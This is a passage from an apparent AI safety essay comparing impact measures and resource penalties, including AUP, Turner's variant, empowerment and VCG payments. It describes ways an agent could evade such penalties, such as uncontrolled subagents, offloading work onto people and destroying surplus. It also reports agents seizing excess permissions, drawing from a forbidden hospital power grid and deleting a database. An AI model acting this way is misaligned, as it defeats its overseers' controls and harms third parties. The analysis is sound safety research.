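Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These changes restrict what the agent can reach or make its mistakes easier to reverse. Penalizing each command more heavily wouldn't have helped much, because any penalty large enough to prevent the deletion would also have prevented most of the harmless commands.

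### Work that other people do

Suppose an agent would use 100 units of energy to move some furniture. Instead, it uses 1 unit to persuade a person to move it, and that person uses 150 because they have to make several trips. Total energy use rises to 151, but the agent's own measured use falls to 1. Because the penalty doesn't count the person's effort, it gives the agent a reason to hand work over even when this wastes energy.

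In the donation experiment, a meter on the agent's spending would also not record the extra 21.3p, because it was the participant's money. The experiment also used participants' time, for which the researchers paid about £12 an hour. Ten minutes cost £2 (about $2.60), more than thirty times as much as the compute for the conversation.

An agent can also write a program and start it on somebody else's server, so that the server's meter records the electricity instead of the agent's. The designer could trace this electricity use when the agent rents the server through its own account, but tracing becomes much harder once the program earns its own money or other people decide to run copies of it.

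### Armstrong's subagents

AUP has a similar problem, which Armstrong (2020) demonstrates in a gridworld in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A subagent here is a second agent that the first one builds. The agent's task is to get a robot onto a blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. If rewards shrink by a tenth with every step, an agent $d$ steps from the red button has an attainable utility of $0.9^d$ for that goal, which is 0.43 at eight steps and 0.90 at one.

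Suppose the agent starts eight steps from the red button, and the short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one. In the simplest version, the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and only gains count as impact. Walking the short route then adds a penalty of up to 0.47. But the agent can instead build a robot from nearby parts and send it along the short route. The penalty stays at zero because the agent itself is still eight steps from the red button.

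This works only if the agent can't command the robot. If the agent could tell the robot to step on the red button, the agent's attainable utility would jump as soon as the robot came near the button. The agent therefore has a reason to build a helper that it doesn't control, though most designers would want the opposite. To avoid a penalty for switching the robot on, the agent can program it to wait until the agent has clearly chosen not to pursue the red button.

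The no-op baseline makes this even easier when AUP looks only one step ahead. Once the robot is running, the agent does nothing, which never differs from the no-op. The simulated waiting in full AUP closes this version of the loophole, and Armstrong accepts that the robot then faces some restrictions, such as having to stay off the red button. But forbidding the robot to press the button is a much weaker limit than restricting the ability to press it.

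Measures that penalize losses are harder to get around. If the agent gives the robot its only pair of legs, the agent can no longer reach the red button, and it is penalized for that loss. AUP penalizes both gains and losses, so the agent has to keep enough ability without gaining too much. Armstrong compares this to someone who carries little cash but keeps a bank card. The balance gets harder to strike with every auxiliary goal, and his worked examples have only one. Still, a capable agent would have far more options than a robot in a small grid.

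Naiff and Goel call measures of this kind *indexical*, because they depend on what one agent can do. They point out that the agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building a robot. A measure of the world's state, such as the list that includes the air pressure in Dhaka, doesn't depend on who caused a change, so the agent can't evade it by handing the work to somebody else.

Turner's reply, published on his blog TurnTrout, relies on a version of AUP that uses the agent's own task reward $R$ as the auxiliary goal. Because the penalty only ever subtracts from that reward,

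$$V^*_R(s) \ge V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s).$$

The left side is the task reward the agent could attain from situation $s$, and the right side is the task reward it could attain after penalties. The agent can't keep the left side low while the right side rises sharply, and he argues that this should rule out tricks like Armstrong's. The inequality limits what the agent can gain for its own task, but not what a helper does to other people when this makes no difference to the task.

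### Which of these effects would AUP register?

AUP does much better than a compute meter on the deleted database. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to send a message to every executive on Lemkin's list. Deleting the list without a backup reduces the attainable utility of this goal to zero, while deleting it with a working rollback reduces it only slightly, since the agent could restore the data first. The penalty therefore depends on whether the loss is reversible and on what the agent believes. An agent that wrongly believed a rollback was impossible would compute a larger penalty and have more reason not to delete the database.

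AUP would also penalize the dam, provided that some auxiliary goals involve the water or the valley. It is less likely to penalize the release of a secret, because the agent still has its own copy and can do nearly everything it could before. The penalty for releasing it is large only if the designer included goals that depend on secrecy.

AUP penalizes persuasion only when it changes how well the agent can achieve its auxiliary goals. If an agent persuades a technician to carry out its requests, many of these goals become easier to achieve, so AUP penalizes this just as it penalizes picking up a spare battery. If the agent instead persuades a retired teacher to put her savings into a worthless investment run by someone else, it gains no money and no helper. None of its attainable utilities changes, so the penalty is zero even though the teacher loses her savings.

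The designer also cannot assume that people will stop cooperating with an agent that misleads them, which would reduce its abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up ($r = 0.05$).

Adding an auxiliary goal about the listener's opinions is of limited help. Suppose the goal is for the teacher to keep her original view of the investment. If the agent talks her out of that view, the attainable utility for this goal falls only to the extent that the agent would struggle to talk her back into it. A very persuasive agent could do that easily, so it would incur a smaller penalty than a less persuasive agent for the same change of mind.

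Turner might answer that AUP isn't meant to prevent harms like this. On TurnTrout he presents it as a way to discourage agents from gaining power, based on the conjecture that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they reward seeking power. One pensioner's ruin isn't a catastrophe in this sense, but a designer who wants an agent to change little beyond what its task requires would still count her loss as a side effect.

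### Metering people's time and attention

A designer could count other people's time as part of the agent's resource use. At £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation would add £2.80 to the agent's recorded use, and if the agent got a person to move furniture, the hours this took would be added too. Counting time should also discourage mass campaigns, because a million conversations of this length would take about 233,000 hours, which would be expensive even at a low hourly rate.

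Time is still a poor guide to how much effect a conversation has. In the persuasion experiments, the restricted models kept people waiting about ten minutes per conversation, while the unrestricted models replied at once and were more persuasive. A penalty on waiting time would therefore fall more heavily on the less persuasive models. A penalty on the number of words people read would fall more heavily on the unrestricted models, at about 1,900 words compared with 350 for the restricted ones. But it would also treat an hour of teaching that someone wanted as worse than one false sentence about a rollback.

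The larger difficulty is accounting for what people do after the conversation. To count a donation against the agent, the designer has to know whether the person would have donated anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate the extra 21.3p because they had a control group of 341 people, but their estimate is only an average. The effect on a single listener can't be measured, because nobody observes what she would have done without the conversation. The designer would need a baseline and a model of human behaviour, and would have to monitor how people spent their money and time for months afterwards.

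Someone would also have to decide where the agent's responsibility ends. A listener may persuade her friends, who then spend their own evenings on the cause. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a commenter asks who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and notes that the answer depends partly on Carl's age. Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring in measuring impact. That may be right for a measure of the agent's abilities, but anyone who adds other people's resource use to the agent's total has to decide how much of it the agent is responsible for.

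Counting human attention as a resource would also give the agent a reason not to consult its supervisor. The designer could exempt these consultations, but then the agent could use as much of the supervisor's attention as it liked, including to argue for fewer restrictions.

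## Should an agent pay for acquiring resources, holding them or using them?

An agent that persuades people to give it money can build up a large balance while spending almost nothing, so a penalty on *use*, which means spending or consuming a resource, would be tiny. The designer could instead penalize *acquisition*, which is gaining control of a resource, or *holding*, which is keeping control of it. The choice matters because two agents can rank in opposite orders depending on which quantity is measured, and an agent can avoid each penalty in a different way.

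### Two agents that start with $1,000

Suppose two agents each start with $1,000. The earner makes $1,000,000 and then spends $100. The spender makes nothing and spends $900.

| What the designer penalizes | Earner | Spender | Larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 | $900 | Spender |
| Gross acquisition | $1,000,000 | $0 | Earner |
| Final balance | $1,000,900 | $100 | Earner |
| Peak balance | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Earner |

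Measuring impact by spending makes the spender look nine times worse than the earner. Using final balance instead makes the earner look about 10,000 times worse than the spender, and using peak balance makes the earner look about 1,000 times worse.

The better ranking depends on whether the designer worries more about what an agent has already done or what it could do next. The spender may have bought $900 worth of weedkiller and poured it into a river. The earner may have disturbed nobody so far, but it can now hire staff, rent machines or outbid people for things they need.

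### What each penalty encourages

Let $m_0$ be the starting balance, $A$ the total the agent acquires, $U$ the total it uses, and $m_T$ the final balance. Then

$$m_T = m_0 + A - U.$$

A penalty on use subtracts $cU$, which doesn't include $A$, so the agent can hoard without penalty, and it often has a reason to. Suppose the broomstick is 99.9% sure of filling its cauldron, and a million dollars in reserve would raise this to 99.91% by covering unlikely repairs. It takes the million if doing so isn't penalized, even though it expects to spend hardly any of it. Holding resources can also affect other people even if the agent never uses them. If an agent books all twenty meeting rooms in a building and leaves them empty, nobody else can meet there.

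A penalty on acquisition subtracts $cA$, so the agent can use up whatever it started with, such as the spender's $900, without penalty. A robot with a full battery would drain it for tiny improvements. It would also have a reason not to recharge, because returning the battery full would incur a larger penalty than returning it empty.

Still, penalizing acquisition has an advantage. If the agent can't borrow, its balance can't fall below zero, so

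$$U \le m_0 + A.$$

Limiting how much an agent acquires also limits how much it can use, and the designer can make this limit tight by giving the agent a small starting balance. An agent whose use is limited can still acquire any amount. If the designer can penalize only one, acquisition seems the better choice, provided the starting balance is small.

Penalizing the final balance creates a stranger incentive. Substituting from the first equation gives

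$$c\,m_T = c\,m_0 + cA - cU.$$

The minus sign means that the agent gains $c$ for every dollar it gets rid of. With $c$ at 0.000001 per dollar, the earner's penalty is about 1, which could cancel its whole reward for the task. It can avoid the penalty by burning the money or giving it to another agent that will help it later. Burning banknotes may do little harm, but burning a million litres of surplus fuel would be a much larger side effect than leaving it in the tank. Penalizing only the change from the starting balance leaves the incentive the same, because the starting balance is a constant.

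A penalty on the peak balance removes the reason to dispose of resources just before the count, since doing so can't lower a peak that has already occurred. But an agent that starts with $1,000 could earn and spend another $1,000 a thousand times, moving a million dollars through its account without the balance ever exceeding $2,000. It could also stay at its peak forever without further penalty. Penalizing each dollar for each day it is held would fix this last problem, but would again encourage the agent to dispose of resources.

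The designer can reduce the agent's incentive to destroy a surplus by reclaiming it at the end without counting it in the agent's score. Combining this with a small starting balance and a penalty on gross acquisition seems better than using any of the four penalties alone. The designer still has to know when the agent has acquired something.

### Loans, rentals, passwords and free resources

Suppose the earner borrows its million for one day and pays $200 in interest. If the designer subtracts debts from assets, the earner's wealth never rises, and it spends only $200. Yet it controls a million dollars for that day. The designer can correct this by counting the loan as an acquisition, but shouldn't then count the repayment as spending, because that would give the agent a reason to default.

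Similarly, an agent that rents 1,000 machines for an hour owns none of them but can run the same programs as an owner during that hour. Counting the machine-hours under the agent's control would treat renting and owning alike. It would also include machines that the agent reserves but leaves idle, which an electricity meter would miss.

Access rights are harder to count because they don't run out. An administrator's password works as well after a hundred logins as after one, and an agent can copy it before returning it. Access rights also have no natural unit, since one password might open a single folder while another might let the agent delete every customer's account. The designer can at least list the permissions a task needs and revoke them afterwards, which is more reliable than asking the agent to give a password back.

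A penalty on spending also misses free resources, such as trial credits from a cloud provider or an idle computer that its owner has left unlocked. Physical units, such as hours of computing, work better here because they count resources that nobody charges for. Whether to penalize a free resource can also depend on the reason for the penalty. A solar panel on the agent's own roof deprives nobody of sunlight, but its electricity increases what the agent can do. A designer would therefore penalize acquiring that electricity to limit the agent's power, but not to prevent losses to other people.

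### What AUP makes of the two agents

AUP measures changes in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, rather than changes in its money, and counts both gains and losses. Suppose every auxiliary goal has an attainable utility of $m/(m+1000)$ when the agent has $m$ dollars. This invented formula reflects the fact that each extra dollar helps less. Both agents start at 0.5. The earner finishes at about 0.999 and the spender at about 0.091. If we treat everything each agent does as one action and compare it with doing nothing, the scaled penalties are about 1.00 for the earner and 0.82 for the spender.

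AUP therefore treats the two agents as almost equally disruptive. This is reasonable if losing options matters as much as gaining them. But it is a serious mistake for a designer who mainly fears that an agent will become too powerful to stop, because the spender has only made itself weaker. A measure that counted only gains would give the earner the same penalty as AUP does and the spender none.

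### Turner's gains-only variant

In 2020, Turner proposed a variant of AUP that penalizes only gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals. He was thinking of agents far more capable than people, and wanted them to pursue their goals without becoming more able to do so.

He began with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is active and 0 otherwise. The ability to survive is a plausible proxy for power, since money, allies and control over the off-switch all help an agent survive. But a clever agent could build a machine that monitors its behaviour and limits its survival whenever it pursues the survival goal. The agent could then gain power for its real task while its measured ability to survive stayed the same.

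Turner responded by making the task reward $R$ the auxiliary goal. An agent usually gains power in order to do better at its task, so it can't easily separate the gain from the thing being measured. He then made three more changes:

- The measure ignores the reward that an action earns immediately, so that the agent isn't penalized simply for doing its job.
- It divides by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing. Turner thought that raising attainable utility from 0.9 to 0.99 might require taking power from people, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 might not. A raw difference would treat the second change as larger.
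- It ignores losses. Cautious plans often leave an agent less able to collect reward, and so does taking an opportunity that exists only once. He didn't want to discourage either.

The result is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\,0\bigr)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $s_a$ is the situation after action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ is the situation after the no-op. $V^*_R$ is the task reward the agent could attain from a situation, and $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$ is what it could attain if it first did nothing for one step. If doing nothing is optimal, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing.

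A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose the best action earns nothing immediately, and waiting changes nothing except the time. The agent's attainable reward is then $V$ now, $V/\gamma$ after the action, and $V$ after waiting, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The fraction in the penalty is

$$\frac{V/\gamma - V}{V - \gamma V} = \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the best action in a situation incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$, however large $V$ is. Taking one step down a corridor therefore incurs about the same penalty as seizing a million dollars, if each is the best action in its situation. Comparing penalties is more informative within a single situation, because an action that gains less than the best one incurs a smaller penalty.

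An agent nine steps from a goal worth 1 would therefore incur a penalty of about $\lambda$ for each of the first eight steps. The last step adds no penalty because it uses up the reward. The walk is worth about $1 - 8\lambda$, so the agent stays where it is when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.125. Turner tested the variant on the off-switch gridworld and found that the agent disabled the switch only when $\lambda$ was at most 0.125. In an earlier version without simulated waiting, the agent had disabled it at any $\lambda$ up to 1. He noted that the penalty came from following the best route before reaching the goal, which fits this calculation.

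### Is the agent's own reward a good proxy for power?

Krakovna objected that this design sets the task reward against the penalty. She expected the agent to either do nothing or maximize its reward, depending on $\lambda$. The corridor has this problem, although the agent's only useful action there is to walk towards the goal. She suggested testing the variant in an environment with three possible outcomes, in which the agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, does so while taking over the world, or does nothing. With a good measure, the agent would produce the first outcome at some value of $\lambda$, instead of only ever producing one of the other two.

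Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the variant discarded the best feature of AUP. An agent's ability to achieve many random goals is a fairly good proxy for its power, but its ability to achieve one goal is much less informative. He also pointed out that limiting the agent's ability to achieve its own goal protects people's ability to achieve theirs only if both depend on the agent's overall power. Shah doubted that the penalty would keep this power low without making the agent useless.

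Shah and Turner also disagreed about whether an agent can pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Turner imagined telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Shah replied that this was clear only because Turner had named two forbidden actions. He asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, buy another factory, make people work longer hours, or switch to steel that caused fewer defects. Turner agreed that these were good questions but still thought there was a natural idea behind the instruction.

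The same difficulty affects a penalty on acquisition. Repairing a machine restores capacity that the factory had yesterday but adds to what it has today, so whether the repair counts as a gain depends on the baseline. Turner's strongest example avoids this problem because its two plans leave the agent with such different amounts of resources. Under both plans the agent makes ten paperclips a day, but under one it also takes over the planet and controls enough factories to make millions, though it never makes that many. A count of the steel and electricity that go into paperclips would be the same for both plans, but any reasonable measure of holding would distinguish them.

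Krakovna's other main objection was that the variant can't prevent side effects even in principle, because it ignores losses. She imagined an AI whose task is to design viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, this might not help the AI design more viruses. In that case, the variant would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. Standard AUP would do better if some of its auxiliary goals depended on living people.

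Turner answered that he was trying to solve a different part of the problem first. A very capable agent might avoid breaking vases because it knows this would get it into trouble, as long as people still have power over it. If nobody can stop such an agent from seeking power, nobody can stop it from both seeking power and breaking vases. He also argued that random auxiliary goals would fail in this setting, because the agent could build a device that held its measured abilities constant while it took control. Krakovna replied that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world.

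Krakovna seems right that a low-impact agent needs protection against losses. Turner himself called the variant wildly inappropriate for environments such as SafeLife, where the concern is side effects, and accepted that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. He remained slightly more optimistic about the approach for extremely capable agents. The evidence for that optimism was thin, since Krakovna knew of no test beyond the off-switch gridworld.

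Armstrong's subagents are a problem for this variant too. He described one that the agent could build without a penalty, because at each step the agent would be equally able to attain reward whether it kept building or paused. Turner credited someone he named only as Ofer with discovering this problem. The variant doesn't prevent an agent from changing what its measured ability means by restricting its own future actions.

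### SysAdmin counts what the task did not need

Researchers who study language-model agents have to decide what counts as acquisition. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) judge it against the minimum set of resources and permissions that a task requires. They placed seven models in a simulated Linux system and gave them administrative work, such as creating a user account with permission to read some log files. An agent that also gives itself unrestricted administrator access while creating the account has acquired more than the task requires.

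Each of the seven models attempted a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four sets of instructions, making 2,800 task attempts in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, also judged the records, looking for resource acquisition, greater autonomy, self-preservation, unauthorized changes and concealment. Resource acquisition included hoarding resources, exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data.

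The judge flagged 51 attempts, or 1.8%. People reviewed these and agreed with 40. After correction, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.54%. The average score for resource acquisition alone was 0.87% before correction.

These low rates are encouraging, but they depend on what counted as necessary. Azarm and colleagues instructed the judge not to flag unneeded administrator commands when using them was standard practice, even though such commands exceed the strict minimum. They checked only a sample of the attempts the judge passed and assumed the rest were harmless too. Some of Gemini's high score also came from starting the next task in a visible queue without being told to, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking.

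The benchmark modestly supports using effort as a warning sign. The rate of power-seeking was 8.7% in attempts that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% in attempts that took five or fewer. The overall correlation was weak, at about 0.1, and was significant for only two models individually. Grok 4 Fast showed the least power-seeking, partly because it gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks. A limit on turns might therefore prevent some overreach but also considerably reduce the amount of useful work agents complete.

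### A survival simulation where use is fixed

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave agents a more precise measure of need. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns. Each lost one unit of power per turn and needed 12.5 units in total. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a city grid. The instructions forbade using the grid because it supplied hospitals and homes.

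Their Greed Index divides the total power that the group acquired by what four agents need to survive:

$$G = \frac{\text{power acquired}}{4 \times 12.5}.$$

An index above 1 is supposed to indicate that the agents acquired more than the group needed. But the formula omits the power they already had. In the scenario with the most resources, each agent started with 30 units, more than twice what it needed. Every further unit was surplus, so even a small positive index meant that the agents had acquired more than they needed.

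In that scenario, groups of o4-mini agents used the forbidden grid 26.6 times on average and had an index of 5.92, which corresponds to 296 acquired units. The agents started with 120 units between them and needed only about 50, so they finished with about 90 each. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B never used the grid and had an index of only 0.42, but still took 21 unnecessary units from the shared battery.

A penalty on use would not help here, because every surviving agent loses one unit per turn regardless of how much it has. A penalty on acquisition would distinguish o4-mini from Gemini immediately, but it would not distinguish the permitted battery from the forbidden grid unless the designer set a higher rate for the grid.

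The index also doesn't measure how a group divides its resources. In the scarcest scenario, each agent started with 10 units and needed another 2.5, so the group had to acquire 10 units, which gives an index of 0.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average was 0.22, but only 45% of its agents survived. The groups acquired enough power in total, but some agents took more than their share and left others without enough.

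The simulation provides little evidence of how often models would hoard without encouragement, because the prompt told them that survival was their main goal and a warning appeared when their power fell below 5. But one agent's reasoning illustrates the appeal of a reserve. On turn 5, the agent described its 16 units as "dangerously low", even though it needed fewer than ten to reach the end.

### Empowerment has no measure of need

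Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured control without counting resources. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's action gives about a later state of its environment. They wrote it as

$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ the action and $s_*$ a randomly chosen future state. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two doors, and each leads to a different room that it never leaves, its empowerment is one bit. If both doors lead to the same room, it is zero, because knowing which door the agent chose doesn't help to predict where it will be.

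Empowerment is a suitable measure for access rights, which are hard to count in dollars. Song and colleagues tested it on a shopping website where an agent had to find a username and password before it could use the administration pages. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects an error in the estimate.

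Logging in did increase the agent's control, but the task required it. A penalty on empowerment would discourage the agent from logging in, just as a penalty on acquisition would discourage a robot from charging an empty battery. Measuring empowerment can show that a password is important, but the designer must decide whether the agent should have it.

Estimated empowerment can also rise for reasons other than skill. In a set of customer-service tasks, smaller models had higher estimates partly because they made many kinds of invalid requests and received many different error messages. On a simulated copy of Reddit, one Qwen model had a high estimate despite doing badly at its tasks, because it left the test site in about 41% of its attempts and visited the real internet. The second estimate is a poor measure of the model's skill, but it would be useful to a designer watching for unnecessary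 access.

This version of empowerment depends on how the agent actually behaves, whereas attainable utility depends on the best it could do. A password the agent holds but never uses may add little to its estimated empowerment in later steps, even if the agent could use it to delete everything. The measure is therefore better at detecting when an agent acquires and exercises control than at showing how much unused control it has.

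## Do market prices measure what an agent's resource use costs others?

Measures of what an agent has, such as its bank balance or an estimate of its empowerment, don't show what others lose when it uses resources. If an agent rents a computer for an hour, somebody else who wanted that hour has to wait or do without, and their loss depends on what they would have done with it. Nobody measures this loss directly, but a market price may give a rough estimate.

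### What one more unit is worth to somebody else

A competitive market has many buyers and sellers, and none of them can change the price alone. Only people who value an hour of computing at more than the price buy it, so the buyer closest to giving up values the last hour at roughly the price. *Economics Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a textbook chapter, interprets the price on a demand curve as the most someone would pay for one more unit. If an agent takes an hour, this buyer drops out first and loses something worth about the price.

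The purchase might instead lead suppliers to produce an extra hour. Society then gives up the labour, electricity and materials used to produce it, and competition keeps the price close to the cost of those inputs too. *Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects* (Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, 2011) adopts both ideas as postulates for judging whether a project benefits a whole country. For a small purchase, the price approximates the opportunity cost however the market adjusts.

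This makes spending a candidate measure of impact on others. A designer who penalizes the use of several resources has to weight each one, and can use market prices as the weights. If electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and a nurse's time costs $45 an hour, an hour of the nurse's time counts 300 times as much as a kilowatt-hour. The designer doesn't have to choose that ratio or any auxiliary goals.

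### A hundred machine-hours

Suppose a data centre has a fixed supply of 100 machine-hours to sell. Other people buy $q$ hours when the price is $200 - q$ dollars per hour. Their most valuable use of an hour is worth almost $200, and their hundredth most valuable is worth about $100. Without the agent, they buy all 100 hours at $100 each.

If the agent takes $x$ hours, the others give up their $x$ least valuable uses and lose

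$$\int_{100-x}^{100}(200-q)\,dq = 100x + \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

The price rises to $100 + x$ dollars, since only buyers who will pay that much remain.

| Hours the agent takes | Others' loss | Cost at the old price | Cost at the new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.50 | $100 | $101 |
| 10 | $1,050 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 50 | $6,250 | $5,000 | $7,500 |

For one hour, either price is within half a percent of the true loss. For 50 hours, applying the old price to every hour understates the loss by 20%, because that price matches only the least valuable lost use. Applying the new price overstates the loss by 20%, because it matches only the most valuable one. The average of the two prices gives the exact loss here, and Jenkins and colleagues use the same average whenever supply and demand are straight lines.

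Many small purchases can add up to a large one. If 50 copies of an agent each plan to rent one hour, and each estimates the loss as though the others weren't renting, their estimates total $5,025, but the real loss is $6,250.

An agent's payment can also cover the total loss without reaching the people who bore it. When the agent takes 50 hours at the new price, the other users lose $6,250 worth of computing, but their total bill falls from $10,000 to $7,500, so they are $3,750 worse off. The data centre's owner receives $15,000 instead of $10,000. Users and owner together are $1,250 better off, but that does little for a scientist who couldn't finish an experiment. The relevant figure for an impact measure is the $6,250, because it is the value of the work that no longer happens.

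### Charging each participant for the loss it causes

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges participants for this loss directly. Each participant reports how much it values every possible outcome, such as every way of dividing up the machine-hours. An auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest total value. Each participant then pays the loss that its presence imposes on the others:

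$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

Here $v_j(b)$ is the value that participant $j$ reports for outcome $b$, and $a^*$ is the chosen outcome. The first term is the best total value the others could have had without participant $i$, and the second is the total they actually get. If two people bid 10 and 8 for a single item, the higher bidder wins and pays 8, because the other bidder would otherwise have received an item worth 8 to them.

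Suppose the agent values every machine-hour at $150. Total value is highest if it gets 50 hours, because a 51st would displace a use worth more than $150. The agent pays $6,250, exactly what the others lose. Other ways of charging lead it to take a different number of hours:

| How the agent pays | Hours it takes | Payment | Others' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $100 an hour | 100 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
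| Market price, which rises as it buys | 25 | $3,125 | $2,812.50 |
| VCG payment | 50 | $6,250 | $6,250 |

At a fixed price, the agent buys all the data centre's hours, including those worth more to other people. If the market price rises as the agent buys more, it stops early because each extra hour also makes its earlier hours more expensive. That increase only moves money to the data centre's owner, so the agent buys less than would be best for everyone combined. A designer who wants low impact may prefer an agent that buys too little to one that buys too much.

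Under VCG, the agent can't do better by lying. Its value minus its payment equals the total value to everyone, including itself, minus an amount that its report can't change. The outcome with the highest total is therefore best for the agent, and an honest report lets the auctioneer find it.

Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, try to explain why academics admire the VCG design but hardly anyone uses it. Some of their reasons concern revenue, but one matters for measuring impact, because VCG can miss a loss that two participants cause together. Suppose bidder 1 would pay $2 billion for a pair of radio spectrum licences and nothing for one alone, while bidders 2 and 3 would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 win. Without bidder 2, the others' best total would still have been $2 billion, so bidder 2 pays nothing, and the same is true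 of bidder 3. Neither winner is charged for the loss to bidder 1, who valued the pair at $2 billion.

A single bidder who values the pair at only $1 billion can exploit this by entering under two names and bidding $2 billion for one licence under each. It then wins both licences and pays nothing. An agent that can create subagents could do the same. Ausubel and Milgrom find that these problems disappear if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. Machine-hours are often substitutes, but not for someone whose program is useless unless it gets all the hours it needs.

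### Reports from learning agents

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) applies VCG payments to agents that learn from rewards. At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action. The agents carry out the joint action with the highest total reported value, and each agent's payment is subtracted from its reward. If all agents know how their environment works and the others report truthfully, an agent can't gain by lying.

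In the simplest example, two agents are at the entrance to a narrow tunnel, with treasure at the far end worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If they report those values, the first agent enters and pays 90. But suppose the first agent expects to pay 90 and reports only its net gain of 10, while the second still reports 90. The second agent then enters and pays 10, although the first has lost treasure it values at 100. If both agents anticipate their payments, they report 10 and 0. The first agent then enters and pays nothing, although the second has lost treasure it values at 90.

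A short planning horizon can also make VCG payments far too low, even when no agent intends to deceive. The payments depend on the values agents report, and an agent that looks only 50 steps ahead values entering the tunnel at zero if the treasure is 100 steps away.

### Comparing VCG with other people's attainable utility

A designer could instead penalize the agent for reducing what other people are able to achieve:

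$$\text{Penalty} = \sum_j \max\bigl(V_j(s_\varnothing) - V_j(s_a),\,0\bigr).$$

Here $V_j$ is how well person $j$ could achieve their own goals after the no-op ($s_\varnothing$) or after the agent's action ($s_a$). If each person's attainable utility is the dollar value of the machine-hours they can use, this penalty also equals $100x + x^2/2$. It would count the retired teacher's lost savings too, which AUP can miss.

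A VCG payment and a penalty on lost attainable utility differ when an action helps some people and harms others. If the action benefits Bob by $10 and costs Alice $10, their total is unchanged, so the VCG payment can be zero, while the penalty is 10 for Alice's loss. VCG also compares the result with the best arrangement for the others in the agent's absence, which may be better than what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

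Both need a way to compare one person's loss with another's. If Alice rates her prospects out of 10 and Bob rates his out of 1,000, Bob's losses count a hundred times as much unless the designer rescales the ratings. VCG uses money as the common unit and gives people a reason to report honestly, because a high bid may require them to pay. If the designer just asks people how much they would lose, Bob can exaggerate without paying anything and keep the agent away from anything he might want.

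### Losses that prices leave out

An externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction. Suppose generating a kilowatt-hour causes $0.05 of damage to people's health and nobody pays for it. An agent that buys 1,000 kilowatt-hours at $0.15 each spends $150. If three quarters of this electricity comes from extra generation and the rest from customers who cut back, the purchase adds $37.50 of damage. Jenkins and colleagues count pollution only from the extra generation, since the rest of the electricity would have been generated anyway for the customers who cut back.

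Some losses to outsiders are offset by gains to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent whose order for supplies affects a rival vendor's revenue, a manufacturer's cash and possibly workers' safety. The rival's loss is mostly another vendor's gain, but a worker's injury gives no one a matching gain. In the same example, the agent repeats a mistaken order 40 times before anyone looks, so a small uncounted harm per order can add up to a large one.

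Many valuable things have no market price. Nobody sells the silence of a street or the secrecy of a medical record, so an agent can destroy either without paying for it. Lemkin's database had no market price, and the 10-cent cost of a persuasive conversation doesn't include any savings the listener loses. VCG doesn't need a market price, because people can report how much they value keeping a secret. But the auctioneer has to list the possible outcomes first, and fish and people not yet born can't report how much they value them.

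### Payments that exaggerate the loss

Market power has the opposite effect. A company that is the only seller of some software might charge $50 for a copy that costs a cent to deliver. If an agent buys a copy, nobody else goes without one, so the price is 5,000 times the cost to others. An agent penalized for spending would rather rebuild the software with $45 worth of electricity and labour, which other people could have used.

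Wages can mislead in a similar way. If a minimum-wage law sets pay at $20 an hour and an unemployed worker would have taken the job for as little as $12, hiring her uses up time worth $12 to her, and the other $8 is her gain.

Some payments consume nothing. An agent that gives $1,000 to a charity has spent $1,000, but the money still exists and the charity can use it. Taxes are also transfers, although a tax can change what a purchase displaces. Jenkins and colleagues work through an input that sells for $90 before a 15% sales tax, so buyers pay $103.50. If three quarters of a purchase comes from extra production and one quarter from other buyers, the cost to the economy is

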